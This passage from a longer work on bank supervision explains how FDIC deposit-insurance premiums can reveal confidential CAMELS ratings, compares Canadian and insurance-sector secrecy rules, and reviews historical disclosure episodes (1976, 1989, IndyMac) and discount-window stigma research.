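Here *u* is a fixed amount, each *x* is a ratio, and each *m* is a published multiplier. The ratios measure the bank's capital, profits, overdue loans, repossessed property, reliance on deposits placed by brokers, growth over the past year and mix of loans. The last term depends on the examiners. The average grade is

$$\bar{c} = 0.25C + 0.20A + 0.25M + 0.10E + 0.10L + 0.10S$$

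where the letters stand for the six CAMELS components.

The composite rating then limits the rate: each group of ratings has a minimum and a maximum, and a bank whose formula result falls outside them pays the nearest limit. The Kansas City Fed puts the full range for established community banks at 5 to 32 basis points. That includes a 2-basis-point increase that the FDIC applied to all its rates from the first quarter of 2023, as Regulatory Report recorded. Since 2011 the FDIC has charged these rates on a bank's assets minus its tangible capital, instead of on its deposits.

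| Composite rating | Rate before adjustments, in basis points | Yearly premium on a $1 billion assessment base |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 5 to 18 | $0.5 million to $1.8 million |
| 3 | 8 to 32 | $0.8 million to $3.2 million |
| 4 or 5 | 18 to 32 | $1.8 million to $3.2 million |

Suppose the formula gives 25 basis points for a bank with a rating of 2. The bank pays 18, because that is the maximum for its group. If its examiners downgrade it to a 3, that maximum no longer applies and the bank pays at least 25, even if its finances have not changed. The new rate applies from the day the supervisor notifies the bank of the downgrade, so the FDIC may charge two rates within one quarter.

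### How the FDIC prices a large bank

The FDIC gives banks with at least $10 billion in assets a score instead. It first converts a bank's average component grade into a number from 25 to 100, where higher means riskier. An average of 1 becomes 25, 2 becomes 45, and 3 becomes about 78. This number makes up 30 percent of a performance score. The bank's ability to withstand losses on its assets makes up 50 percent, and its ability to withstand a loss of funding makes up 20 percent.

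The FDIC then multiplies the performance score by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, which reflects how much the bank's failure would cost the fund. It can also add or subtract up to 15 points for risks that the scorecard misses. If it wants to add points, it normally has to tell the bank first and let it respond. The final score, *T*, lies between 30 and 90, and the rate is

$$\text{rate} = \text{min} + \left[1.4245\left(\frac{T}{100}\right)^3 - 0.0385\right](\text{max} - \text{min})$$

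With a minimum rate of 5 basis points and a maximum of 32, a bank that scores 50 pays about 8.8 basis points and one that scores 60 pays about 12.3. A bank's score rises by those ten points if its average grade goes from 2 to 3, its other scores stay the same and its loss factor is 1. On an assessment base of $100 billion, the worse grades would cost it about $35 million a year. The rate depends on the cube of the score, so each further ten points adds more, and going from 80 to 90 adds about 8.3 basis points.

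A large bank's composite rating does not by itself set a minimum or maximum insurance rate. Two large banks rated 2 and 4 could in principle pay the same rate if other parts of their scores made up the difference.

### The secrecy rule

One of the two restrictions in the FDIC's *§ 327.4* covers the part of a bank's risk assignment that reflects supervisors' opinions or other confidential information. The FDIC treats that part like an examination report, with the same limits on who may see it.

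The other restriction covers the whole assignment, including any part an outsider could have calculated from published accounts. A bank may not state its assignment "in any advertisement or promotional material, or in any other public place or manner", unless the FDIC permits it or the law requires it. A bank that pays the lowest rate therefore can't tell customers so, and this prevents unraveling, as it does with ratings.

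A bank that thinks its assignment is wrong has 90 days to ask the FDIC for a review. It has to pay in the meantime but gets any excess back with interest. It can't use this procedure to challenge its CAMELS rating. So a bank may pay more because of a rating it considers mistaken, and it can't defend itself by telling the public what it pays and why.

Neither restriction mentions the premium in dollars.

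### Working back from the premium to the rating

If an established small bank with an assessment base of $1 billion reports $2.5 million in premiums for the year, its rate is 25 basis points. A bank rated 1 or 2 pays at most 18 basis points before adjustments, so this bank's rating was very probably 3 or worse.

Even if its rating changed during the year, the bank spent at least half the year with a rating of 3, 4 or 5. If it paid 18 basis points while its rating was 2 and the maximum of 32 after its rating worsened, it would need six months at each rate to average 25. A lower rate in either period would require more time at the worse rating.

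An adjustment could in theory account for the difference. The FDIC charges a bank extra for holding other banks' long-term unsecured debt, at 50 basis points of the amount above a small allowance. To raise its rate from 18 to 25 basis points, this bank would need to hold at least $140 million of that debt, which is implausible for its size. An outsider would also have to check whether a correction to an earlier invoice could have distorted the year's expense, and whether the bank is new, since new banks follow different rules.

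A low premium is harder to interpret. A bank rated 1, 2 or 3 could pay any rate between 8 and 18 basis points. A bank that has issued its own unsecured debt can also get a discount of up to half its rate, so a bank rated 3 could pay as little as 4 basis points.

But the formula gives an outsider a second, more precise method. Suppose the same bank pays 9 basis points. An analyst takes the seven ratios from its public reports, applies the published multipliers and finds that everything except the examiners' grades accounts for 5.7. The other 3.3 must come from the grades. If the multiplier on the average grade is 1.5, the average grade is 2.2. These figures are invented, but once the analyst has allowed for adjustments, the method works for any bank whose rate is not at the minimum or maximum for its group.

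Rounding the premium would not hide the bank's average grade. If the bank reports its premium to the nearest $1,000, the error in the rate is at most 0.005 basis points, which changes the calculated average by less than a hundredth of a grade. But the analyst can't recover each separate grade, because different combinations can give the same weighted average. A bank gets an average of 2.2 if Asset quality is 3 and everything else is 2, but also if Earnings and Liquidity are both 3 and the rest are 2.

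A large bank's premium reveals its total score, because each score between 30 and 90 produces a different rate. The rating is harder to infer from the score, because examiners' grades make up less than a third of the score and the FDIC can adjust it by 15 points. Some other inputs are not public, such as the volume of loans that supervisors have criticized.

In June 2026 the FDIC proposed raising the line between small and large banks from $10 billion in assets to $30 billion. Its staff estimate that this would reclassify 76 institutions as small, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). Those banks would get a simpler pricing method, but outsiders could more easily infer their ratings from their rates. The proposal would also cut small banks' rates by 2 basis points. The maximum for a small bank rated 1 or 2 would then be 16 basis points, so an outsider could still tell that a bank paying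 25 had a worse rating.

### What published accounts reveal

The calculation needs a premium in dollars, and many banks publish one. Listed companies must report their expenses to investors, and listed banks commonly show FDIC insurance as a separate line. The assessment base is not hard to estimate from the same accounts.

Regulators are more careful with their own publications. The Federal Reserve collects the premium expense of larger bank holding companies in a quarterly report and releases most of that report, but it withholds the premium line as confidential commercial information. This also protects the bank's rating, though that is not the stated reason. Withholding the line achieves little for companies that print the figure in their annual reports.

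The premium is still a much weaker signal than a published rating. An annual report appears months after the rating took effect, and few depositors would know how to make the calculation, so the figure is unlikely to start a run. That would change if an analyst did the calculation for every listed small bank and published a ranking, so the secrecy of those banks' ratings depends partly on nobody doing this.

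### Confidential categories in Canada

In its 2014 Core Principles, the International Association of Deposit Insurers, whose members run national insurance schemes, says that an insurer charging risk-based premiums should make its method transparent to the banks, set significantly different prices and keep each bank's result confidential. These aims conflict to some extent, because anyone who sees a bank's premium can learn more from it when the insurer has explained more of its method and set its prices further apart.

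Canada goes further than the United States in trying to close this gap. The Government of Canada's *Canada Deposit Insurance Corporation Deposit Insurance Policy By-law* (1993) sets out the standard policy of the Canada Deposit Insurance Corporation (CDIC), which insures deposits there. A bank may not disclose its premium category, premium rate, total score or any of the scores behind it, "directly or indirectly". It may tell only its affiliates, directors, staff, auditors and lawyers, who must keep the information confidential. The ban also covers information from CDIC or an examiner that someone could use, alone or with other facts, to work out one of the more subjective scores.

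The list does not include the premium in dollars, but a Canadian bank that published that amount along with its insured deposits would give readers most of what they need to calculate the rate. CDIC could reasonably call that indirect disclosure. The American rule has no equivalent wording.

Canada also keeps a bank's deposit insurance premium more secret than its examination rating. Examiners rate banks from 1 to 8, and a bank may disclose its rating if the examiner gave it the rating directly and did not forbid disclosure. The government allows no such exception for the premium category or rate.

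A newer regulation, the Government of Canada's *Canada Deposit Insurance Corporation Differential Premiums By-law* (2025), has been in force since April 29, 2026. Under it, CDIC puts each bank in a category every January and July and normally charges it the average of the two categories' rates. A new bank usually starts in category 2, but it goes in category 3 if the authorities have formally placed it in a stage of intervention. Anyone who learned that an independent new bank was in category 3 would therefore know that the authorities had intervened.

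The averaging makes it slightly harder to infer a bank's category from its rate, since one bank might reach a given average by staying in the same category and another by moving between two. For the premium year that began in May 2026, however, CDIC uses only the July category, so each bank's rate corresponds to a single category.

### The insurers' advertising ban

American insurance companies face a narrower restriction. State regulators calculate how much capital each insurer needs for the risks it takes, called its risk-based capital, and intervene in stages as its actual capital falls towards that amount. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners' model law forbids insurers, agents and brokers to advertise an insurer's risk-based capital level or make public statements about it.

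Yet the figures are public. An insurer's annual statement to regulators includes both its adjusted capital and the amount of capital at which the regulator may take control. If these are $600 million and $200 million, anyone can calculate the ratio of 300 percent, but the insurer can't put it in an advertisement.

The drafters' reason was that regulators designed the measure to find weak insurers, not to rank strong ones. An insurer at 600 percent is not twice as safe as one at 300 percent, but its salespeople would be tempted to say it is. The same objection would apply to a bank that advertised that its premium was 5 basis points and a rival's was 7.

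The insurers' rule lets investors and analysts study the numbers but keeps those numbers out of sales pitches. This is a plausible compromise for insurers, because most of their customers can't all withdraw their money within hours. The same rule would be riskier for banks with many uninsured depositors, who could see an analyst's table of weak banks even if no one advertised it.

The model law also lets an insurer publish a rebuttal if it can prove to its state regulator that a published statement about its capital level is materially false. The FDIC's rule has no such exception, so a bank facing a false rumour about its premium category would have to ask the FDIC for permission to answer.

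## When official judgments of banks became public: 1976, 1989 and 2008

The Federal Reserve released Silicon Valley Bank's ratings after the bank had failed. In three earlier cases, the public learned of official doubts about banks that were still open. In January 1976, newspapers printed regulators' lists of problem banks. Starting in 1989, Congress required supervisors to publish their formal enforcement orders. In June 2008, a senator released a letter that questioned whether the mortgage lender IndyMac was sound. Only the 1989 law changed the rules permanently, so it gives the best evidence on how supervisors behave when they know outsiders will read their judgments.

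### The problem banks of January 1976

On Sunday, January 11, 1976, the Washington Post reported that First National City Bank (Citibank) and Chase Manhattan were on the Comptroller of the Currency's list of problem banks. The headline ran across six columns of the front page. According to Time, the chairmen of both banks cut short trips and began drafting rebuttals. The Post had also obtained details of Chase's July 1974 examination, the subject of the Federal Reserve Board's *Chairman Arthur F. Burns statement regarding Washington Post article* (1976).

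Nine days after the first story, a House subcommittee questioned the Comptroller's deputies. The transcript is in the House Committee on Government Operations' *Regulation of Problem Banks* (1976). Robert Bloom, the first deputy comptroller, denied that his office kept a "problem bank list". He said the Post had apparently seen a list of banks whose criticized loans came to at least 65 percent of their capital. For that figure, the office counted all "substandard" loans and half of those that examiners had called "doubtful" or marked for special mention.

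In an invented example, a bank has $100 million of capital and $800 million of loans. Examiners find $40 million of substandard loans, $20 million of doubtful ones and $30 million that deserve special mention. The weighted total is 40 + 10 + 15, or $65 million, so the bank goes on the list.

Bloom complained that readers who saw "65 percent" thought most of the bank's loans were bad. He put the true share at 1 to 3 percent of loans. But he also testified that loans were typically seven to ten times capital, which makes 65 percent of capital equal to 6.5 to 9.3 percent of loans. He had better evidence for his claim that few criticized loans end in losses. Citibank had reported losing money on only 2 to 3 percent of them over three or four years.

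The leak also included a grade of "2 DP/3", from the scale the Comptroller used before CAMELS. The 2 was for capital, on a scale of 1 to 4. D meant the worst classes of loans exceeded 80 percent of capital, P meant poor management, and the 3 was the overall grade, also out of 4. The subcommittee's chairman, Benjamin Rosenthal, asked whether either New York bank had this grade. Bloom would not answer, but he said the grade had been "all over the Washington Post".

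Neither bank suffered a run. Westbrook Murphy, the Comptroller's chief counsel, testified that there had been "practically no reaction" in the shares of the banks' parent companies or in the market for certificates of deposit, where large investors lend to banks. Deposit insurance then covered only $40,000, so these investors had a great deal to lose. Murphy said they already knew, because the banks had published most of the underlying figures and many analysts had reached the same conclusion as the examiner.

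A run would have helped Murphy's case for keeping examinations secret, which makes his testimony more believable. But he also had reason to reassure depositors, and he gave no figures. Bloom said the effect on the banks was very hard to estimate. He thought it might have been much worse if the Comptroller had not spent that Sunday getting more favorable stories into some of the same newspapers.

The leaked judgments were out of date and only partly matched how the banks later fared. Chase did have serious problems. According to Fortune's (2017) profile of its chairman, David Rockefeller, Chase's earnings fell 36 percent between 1974 and 1976, while earnings at the four other largest bank holding companies rose by 12 to 31 percent. Citibank was one of those four, yet the Post's headline had treated the two banks alike. Because Bankers Trust, another large bank, was in financial difficulty,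 the Federal Reserve openly refused in August 1976 to let it make an acquisition. The San Francisco Examiner's *Financial problems claimed at big bank* (1976) noted that Bankers Trust had not been on a leaked list dated January 1975.

The leak had a clearer effect on oversight of the supervisors. Bloom refused to hand over the two banks' examination reports even in a closed session, and the subcommittee voted 6 to 1 to recommend a subpoena. GAO (then the General Accounting Office), Congress's auditor, later recorded that the banking agencies gave it unlimited access to their examination reports in April 1976, on condition that it keep certain information confidential. This let Congress check how examiners worked without publishing their judgments of individual banks.

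### The law of 1989

A supervisor that cannot persuade a bank to fix its problems can issue a formal order listing what the bank must do, such as raise capital or write off bad loans. A bank that disobeys can face fines or lose its deposit insurance. American supervisors had issued such orders since 1966 without routinely publishing them.

In 1985 the FDIC, then under William Isaac, proposed to publish its enforcement actions against banks. *Regulators' Disclosure Decisions* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2019) reports that only 57 of the 768 letters the FDIC received supported the idea. Banks warned of runs, and the proposal stalled. Congress required publication in 1989, during the savings and loan crisis, when more than 100 insured banks were failing every year.

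The law covered cease-and-desist orders signed after August 9, 1989. Banks could still avoid publicity by negotiating a "written agreement" with their supervisor, until Congress extended the law to those agreements starting in late November 1990.

The FDIC issued 2,398 formal orders over safety and soundness between 1980 and 1995, and 89 percent went to banks rated 4 or 5, so anyone who reads that a bank is under such an order can be fairly sure it has one of those ratings. The law still disclosed much less than Klein's plan to publish every rating would have.

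### What investors and depositors did

Jordan, Peek and Rosengren (1999), in *The Impact of Greater Bank Disclosure Amidst a Banking Crisis*, studied 35 listed companies that owned banks under these orders. They looked for the first news report of each order, which usually came from the company itself before the regulator published anything. They then estimated how each company's shares normally moved with the stock market and calculated the abnormal return, the part of a day's price change that the market did not explain:

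$$\text{abnormal return} = r_{\text{bank}} - (\alpha + \beta\, r_{\text{market}})$$

Here *r* is a day's return, and α and β come from about a year of earlier trading. If α is zero, β is 1.2 and the market rises 1 percent, the shares should rise 1.2 percent. If they fall 3 percent instead, the abnormal return is −4.2 percent.

Over the three days around the news, the shares' cumulative abnormal returns averaged about −5 percent. After a month, the shares had underperformed the market by more than 8 percent.

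The size of the fall depended on what investors already knew. Shares fell by an average of 8.4 percent at the four companies that had reported no quarterly loss in the previous year, but by only 1.4 percent at the nine that had reported three. This fits Murphy's explanation of the calm in 1976.

Other banks' shares sometimes fell too. After the first order in New England, against Bank of Boston, shares of rival banks in the region fell by an average of 2.6 percent. The one-third of these banks with the most commercial real estate loans fell 6.1 percent, while the one-third with the fewest barely fell. Investors seem to have worked out which banks were likely to have the same problem, whereas in a panic they would probably have sold shares in all the banks.

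Deposits at the 35 companies fell an average of 1.7 percent in the quarter of the announcement. Most of the decline came from large time deposits, which are typically above the insured limit and fell 10.3 percent. Checking balances and small time deposits rose slightly, which fits Diamond's account of deposit insurance. But Jordan and colleagues did not compare these deposits with those at similar banks without orders, and a weak bank in a recession might have lost 1.7 percent of its deposits anyway. They also left out four companies whose shares were already below $2, and these may have been among the weakest.

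In *Do depositors care about enforcement actions?*, Gilbert and Vaughan (2000) studied 87 Federal Reserve announcements of enforcement actions and compared the affected banks with their peers. They found that depositors did not withdraw unusual amounts or demand higher interest rates than at peer banks. They concluded that publication had neither caused runs nor made depositors more watchful.

Anya Kleymenova and Rimmy Tomy found a larger effect when they compared banks under published orders with banks that had been under secret ones. They chose this comparison to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of being in trouble.

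| Study | Comparison | What happened to deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan and colleagues | The same banks at the start and end of one quarter | Total down 1.7 percent, large time deposits down 10.3 percent |
| Gilbert and Vaughan | Before and after the news, against peer banks | No unusual withdrawals |
| Kleymenova and Tomy | Banks under public orders against banks under secret ones | Total lower by 3.2 to 7 percent, with a large fall in uninsured deposits |

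Even the largest of these estimates is far from a run. In a further paper, *Disclosure of Supervisory Actions and Deposit Volatility*, Kleymenova and Tomy found that most of the withdrawn money moved to other banks in the same or surrounding counties, and that deposits returned to the named bank in the years after its order ended. The named bank therefore lost some business to nearby banks for a time because of stigma.

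### Whether publicity made supervisors lenient

The 1989 law makes it possible to test Isaac's prediction that publicity would make examiners lenient, because supervisors issued the same kinds of order before and after it. Kleymenova and Tomy asked the FDIC and the National Archives for the earlier orders several times without success. But when a supervisor lifted an old order after August 1989, it had to publish a termination document that named the bank and gave the date of the original order. The two researchers used these documents to reconstruct some of the orders that supervisors had issued secretly in the four years before the law.

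*Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022) found that supervisors issued more orders, and did so sooner, once they had to publish them. The paper's 2019 draft put the increase at a factor of five for banks with similar finances.

Supervisors also relied more on evidence that outsiders could see. The draft compares a bank at the 75th percentile for non-performing loans with one at the 25th. The first bank was 1.27 times as likely as the second to receive an order when orders were secret, and 1.81 times as likely once they were public. Capital made almost no difference before 1989, but afterwards a bank at the 75th percentile for capital was about half as likely to receive an order as one at the 25th.

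The orders became longer and more complex, with more boilerplate. Supervisors intervened sooner and more often in places where more people read newspapers, which suggests that supervisors were responding to their public audience.

So publicity seems to have made supervisors act more, the opposite of what Isaac predicted. The results are less encouraging for another part of candor, recording what only an examiner can see. An examiner who waits for bad loans to appear in the accounts, then writes an order in standard phrases, can easily defend that order in public but adds little to what analysts already know. Bloom had told Congress in 1976 that a report written for publication "would be a different report". The orders became more frequent, but they also changed roughly as he predicted.

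The study can't show whether bankers became less frank with examiners, which Bloom thought was the greater danger. He said bankers let examiners see anything they wanted without a lawyer present, which no other federal inspector could expect. Examination reports stayed secret after 1989, so a manager's remarks to an examiner were still protected. A law that published the reports would test bankers' frankness much more severely.

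### How far to trust the comparison

The most serious weakness is in the sample of secret orders. A termination document exists only if the order was still in force in August 1989 and a supervisor later lifted it. The sample therefore omits an order issued in 1986 if the bank satisfied its supervisor or failed in 1988.

Suppose supervisors issued 100 orders in the four years before the law and 100 in the four years after it. If only 40 of the earlier orders were still in force in August 1989, a researcher would count 40 before and 100 after, and wrongly conclude that publicity had made orders two and a half times as common. Missing orders could explain the whole fivefold increase only if the count missed four of every five secret orders. Kleymenova and Tomy argue that it misses far fewer because supervisors usually took two to four years to lift an order, which is why the count goes back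 only four years. Missing orders could still explain some of the increase.

The same gap affects their findings on bank failures. Chicago Booth's *Teamwork Counts More for Men Than Women*, a digest of several studies, summarizes their July 2020 draft as finding that banks under public orders were 36 to 45 percent more likely to fail than banks under secret ones, and failed nearly nine months earlier. But banks that failed quickly under a secret order are the most likely to be missing from the data, so the figures understate the failure rate under secret orders.

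Other changes came at about the same time. The savings and loan crisis was at its height, but Kleymenova and Tomy (2021) report that their results hold when they account for it and for competition from savings associations. The 1991 law that introduced risk-based premiums is a harder problem. It also required supervisors to take set steps when a bank's capital fell below set levels, and the study's sample includes the resulting orders. That law alone would have made supervisors pay more attention to capital, even if no one had published the orders. But it does not explain why newspaper circulation mattered, which is the best evidence that publicity had its own effect.

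Strict supervision can also cause banks to fail without any publicity. The slides *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026) compare banks under stricter and more lenient supervision around the 2008 financial crisis. Stricter supervision raised the chance of failure by 3.2 percentage points and made failures happen more than 400 days earlier. If supervisors became stricter after 1989, banks would have failed more often and sooner even if depositors had never read an order.

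A faster failure is not always worse, because a bank that is going to fail usually loses more money the longer it stays open. In the same comparison, failures under strict supervision cost the deposit insurer less relative to the bank's size, though the result is statistically weak. Kleymenova and Tomy also found that banks under public orders improved their capital and the quality of their loans, so publicity may have led some banks to recover and others to close sooner.

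### The letter about IndyMac

On June 26, 2008, Senator Charles Schumer of New York released a letter to the OTS and the FDIC. He wrote that IndyMac, a California savings bank with about $32 billion in assets, was deteriorating and might collapse, and that regulators might not be ready. Depositors could easily assume that Schumer, a member of the Senate Banking Committee, knew something they didn't, even though his letter was not a rating.

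Depositors withdrew more than $1.3 billion over the next 11 business days, by the OTS's count. On July 7 IndyMac announced that it was no longer well capitalized and would stop most of its lending. The OTS closed it on July 11 and called the run that followed the letter the immediate cause. Its director, John Reich, criticized Schumer for interfering but admitted that nobody could know whether the bank would have survived without the run. Schumer answered that the OTS should have stopped the bank's careless lending years earlier.

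Later findings mostly support Schumer. The Treasury Department's inspector general, who reviewed the failure in February 2009, put the withdrawals at $1.55 billion, about 7.5 percent of deposits. He concluded that the run affected when the bank failed, but that the underlying cause was how IndyMac was managed. The bank had grown quickly by making mortgages with little proof of borrowers' incomes. When investors stopped buying such loans in 2007, it was left holding billions of dollars' worth. It lost $614 million in 2007 and $184 million in the first quarter of 2008.

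By the end of 2008 the FDIC expected IndyMac's failure to cost its fund $10.7 billion, about a third of the bank's assets. Withdrawals of $1.55 billion can't explain a loss that large. A run can force a bank to sell assets at low prices, but IndyMac's assets had lost much of their value before the letter. Unlike the sound bank in Diamond's example, IndyMac seems to have been a bad bank already, and the withdrawals hastened its failure.

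The inspector general also found that an OTS official had let IndyMac backdate new capital, counting $18 million that its parent company contributed in May 2008 as if it had arrived by the end of March. IndyMac could then report that it was well capitalized for that quarter, which let it take deposits from brokers without the FDIC's permission. If the OTS had insisted on the real figure, depositors would have had bad news weeks before Schumer wrote.

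His letter may still have done harm. If regulators were close to selling the bank, the run could have lowered the price they got. But the run could also have saved money by ending the losses sooner, and the official findings do not show which effect was larger.

### Why leaks and routine publication differ

Bloom, who defended secrecy in 1976, told the same subcommittee that it would help the public to know more about every bank on a uniform basis. He objected to newspapers singling out one or two. A reader who learns that Citibank is on a list cannot tell how many other banks are on it, or how bad a bank must be to qualify. If supervisors publish every order as they issue it, depositors can compare banks and learn from experience that most orders do not lead to a failure within days.

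Routine publication also lets depositors learn from the absence of an order. After a leak, depositors at every bank not named have to wonder whether theirs is on the part of the list that the newspaper didn't get. Once supervisors have to publish all formal orders, a depositor who finds none against her bank can be fairly sure that none exists, although the bank may still have a poor rating.

Secrecy makes it harder to respond to a leak. Bloom could say that the banking system was sound, but he could not discuss Chase's rating without breaking the secrecy rule he had come to defend. A published order sets out both the problem and the remedy, so the bank can tell its customers what it is doing about each point.

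But leaks reveal more of what supervisors really think. The examiner who gave a bank's management a P in 1974 did not expect the grade to appear in a newspaper, whereas supervisors writing orders since 1989 have known that depositors, reporters and the bank's lawyers would read them. The market's calm response to those orders is therefore good evidence of how it reacts to published orders, but weaker evidence of how it would react to the blunter opinions in an examination report.

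## Emergency loans that banks avoid: the discount window and its relatives

Leaked lists and published orders show outsiders what supervisors think of a bank. A bank can also signal weakness by borrowing from the discount window, a standing facility through which the Federal Reserve (the Fed) lends to banks against collateral. The window exists so that a sound bank doesn't fail for lack of cash. Yet many banks will pay a higher interest rate elsewhere because they don't want anyone to find out they used it. Economists can use those higher rates to put a price on stigma, which they can't easily do for a secret rating.

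### How the window works

Each of the Fed's regional Reserve Banks has its own window, where it makes short-term loans at a rate generally a little above the market's (Ennis and Price 2020). The borrower pledges collateral, and the Reserve Bank lends up to the value it assigns to that collateral, minus a safety margin. It accepts assets that private lenders usually refuse, such as ordinary business loans. *Discount Window Stigma After the Global Financial Crisis* (Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar 2024) reports that such illiquid assets made up two-thirds of the collateral behind window loans in 2023. In March of that year, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank had pledged too little collateral to borrow what they needed to meet withdrawals.

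Before 2003, the Fed lent through the discount window at a rate below its target for overnight loans between banks. Armantier (2014), in *Why Do Banks Feel Discount Window Stigma?*, notes that the Fed worried about banks borrowing too much at this subsidized rate. It therefore made each bank try other lenders first and explain why it needed the money. An outsider who learned that a bank had borrowed from the window could reasonably conclude that nobody else would lend to it.

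In 2003 the Fed replaced these rules with "primary credit", which any bank in good condition could get with few or no questions. According to the Richmond Fed, policymakers expected the change to reduce stigma. But the Fed also set the new rate a full percentage point above its target, so that banks would go to the market first. A window loan no longer proved that other lenders had refused, but it still suggested that the bank couldn't borrow at the normal rate. The Fed halved this penalty in 2007 and suspended it in March 2020.

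### Why a loan looks like distress

Banks fear that depositors, lenders or analysts will detect a discount window loan and take it as a sign of weakness. Liberty Street Economics (2014), the New York Fed's research blog, says this could lead to a run, a fall in the share price or the loss of other funding. It adds that delaying borrowing may force a bank to sell assets at low prices, which weakens it further.

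Bayes' rule shows how much an outsider should infer from a loan. Let *w* be the share of banks that are weak, and let *a* and *b* be the shares of weak and sound banks that borrow. Then

$$P(\text{weak} \mid \text{loan}) = \frac{w\,a}{w\,a + (1-w)\,b}$$

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 banks, 100 are weak and 900 are sound. If half of the weak banks and 5 percent of the sound ones borrow, 50 borrowers are weak and 45 are sound. A bank known to have borrowed therefore has a 50/95, or about 53 percent, chance of being weak, compared with 10 percent for all banks. The next table shows how this probability changes with different shares.

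| Weak banks that borrow | Sound banks that borrow | Chance that a known borrower is weak |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 85% |
| 50% | 5% | 53% |
| 50% | 25% | 18% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% |

In the first row, most sound banks now avoid borrowing because they have noticed that outsiders distrust borrowers. Their absence makes the remaining borrowers look worse, which gives the last few sound banks more reason to stop borrowing. In the bottom row, every bank borrows routinely, so outsiders learn nothing about a bank's soundness from a loan.

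Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in March 2026 that if banks use the discount window only in dire trouble, "going to the window signals that things are really bad", according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators set sights on liquidity coverage ratio reform* (2026).

*Over-the-counter loans, adverse selection, and stigma in the interbank market* (Ennis and Weinberg 2012; journal version 2013) turned this informal argument into a model. Some banks in the model must make a payment now, but their wealth is in an asset that pays nothing until later and will turn out either good or worthless. Each of these banks looks for another bank with spare cash and may not find one. If it does, the lender can inspect the asset at no cost, and the two banks bargain over the interest rate. In the next period, the borrower sells its asset to outside investors, who sometimes learn whether the asset is good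 but can't see loans between banks.

Under some conditions, investors in the model treat a discount window loan as a bad sign about the bank's asset and offer the bank less. A lender that inspected the asset would be more willing to lend against a good one, so the banks that borrow from the window have worse assets on average.

For example, let a good asset be worth $2. Investors think that 90 percent of the banks that avoided the window have good assets, against 87 percent of those that used it, so they offer $1.80 and $1.74. If there is an even chance that investors will learn the truth before the sale, a bank with a good asset expects to lose half of the 6-cent difference by using the window. It would pay up to 3 cents more on a $1 loan from another bank to avoid that. (These figures too are invented.)

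The loss disappears if investors always learn the truth. This fits what happened after the enforcement orders of the early 1990s, when share prices fell least at banks that had already reported several losses.

### The names published in 1932

Congress created the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC) during the Great Depression to supply banks with cash and restore confidence in them. It began lending to banks confidentially in February 1932. In July the House of Representatives required it to report the borrowers' names and the loan amounts, according to slides by Vossmeyer, *Analysis of Stigma and Bank Behavior*. On August 22 the Clerk of the House, on his own initiative, published the first of several partial lists. The New York Times printed one that month, and more lists appeared in the autumn and early in 1933.

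Depositors had good reason to read them. As Butkiewicz notes in a history of the RFC, there was no federal deposit insurance yet, and people lost part of their savings when their bank failed.

The lists were incomplete, so Anbil (2018), in *Managing stigma during a financial crisis*, could compare banks that appeared on them with banks left off. Depositors withdrew more from the listed banks. Anbil concluded that an emergency lender would reduce stigma by never revealing its borrowers.

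An earlier draft, *Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis* (2017), also found that stigma faded for the first banks listed once later lists named others. The table above predicts this if depositors came to see borrowing as common, though they may also have noticed that the first banks were still open. Anbil dropped this result from the summary of the published version, so it deserves less weight than the main finding.

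The lists were unexpected and incomplete, like the 1976 leak, but the 1976 leak caused no run. Deposit insurance may explain part of the difference, so a modern bank with mostly insured deposits would probably lose less than the banks in Anbil's study.

### What banks paid in 2007 and 2008

When credit markets seized up in August 2007, the Fed cut the penalty on discount window loans to half a percentage point and offered loans for longer than overnight. Banks borrowed hardly any more. Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, later blamed banks' fear that the market would see borrowing as a sign of weakness.

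In December the Fed tried a different design, the Term Auction Facility. Every two weeks it auctioned a fixed amount of 28-day loans to the banks that could borrow primary credit, against practically the same collateral. Ennis and Weinberg describe two features that may have kept stigma away:

- The Fed limited the size of each bid, so there had to be many winners and it was harder to guess who they were.
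- Winners waited three days for their money, so a bid did not suggest that a bank needed cash that afternoon.

Bernanke also credited the competitive bidding and the certainty that the Fed would lend a large amount. Banks wanted these loans from the start. For most of 2008, at least 60 percent of the bids in each auction were above the discount window's rate. These banks were offering to pay more than the Fed would have charged them at the window, where they could borrow against practically the same collateral with a few minutes' paperwork. By then the window lent for 30 days, and later for 90, so the length of the loan doesn't explain the higher bids.

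In a 2015 paper, Olivier Armantier and three other economists estimated that banks paid an average premium of 44 basis points to avoid the discount window during the crisis. On a 28-day loan of $100 million, this comes to about $34,000, which is very little to pay to avoid even a small risk of a run. The banks' behavior therefore shows that they feared exposure, though they may have thought it unlikely.

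The same study, in a passage quoted by Benefits Canada's *The Price of Shame*, reports that banks that used the window may have faced moderately higher borrowing costs and moderately lower share prices, but that these effects were not consistently statistically significant. The banks with the most to fear from exposure had probably avoided the window, so the measured effects probably understate the harm.

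### Weekly totals, and names after two years

The Fed does not name window borrowers at the time of the loan, but it publishes its total lending every week. Until March 2020 it also published a figure for each Reserve Bank district. In the six years before the pandemic, Armantier and colleagues counted an average of 1.1 borrowers a day nationwide, owing a combined $12 million. So if only one district reported a loan, a single bank there was probably responsible. The Fed now publishes only the national total, which hides a small borrower better.

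A published total can hide a small bank's borrowing, but not a very large bank's. On March 15, 2023, five days after Silicon Valley Bank failed, banks owed about $155 billion in discount window loans, up from less than $5 billion on March 9. First Republic Bank had borrowed as much as $109 billion overnight that week. Only a large bank could have borrowed that much, and investors already knew which large banks were in trouble. Klein argued similarly that the FDIC's quarterly total would expose a downgrade at one of the biggest banks.

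Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Fed has also had to publish each borrower's name after two years. Some economists think this made stigma worse, because banks can no longer expect their loans to stay secret permanently. Depositors learn little about a bank's present condition from a two-year-old loan, so a run seems unlikely. Managers might still worry about headlines saying their bank once took a bailout.

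The timing suggests that the law was not the main cause. Banks were already paying 44 basis points to avoid the window before Congress passed the law, and they almost never paid a premium from 2014 to early 2020, when it was in force. But cash was plentiful in those years, and a bank that needs no emergency loan has no reason to pay extra to avoid the window. The window also acquired its bailout label at about the time the law passed, so their effects are hard to separate.

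### Stigma after the financial crisis

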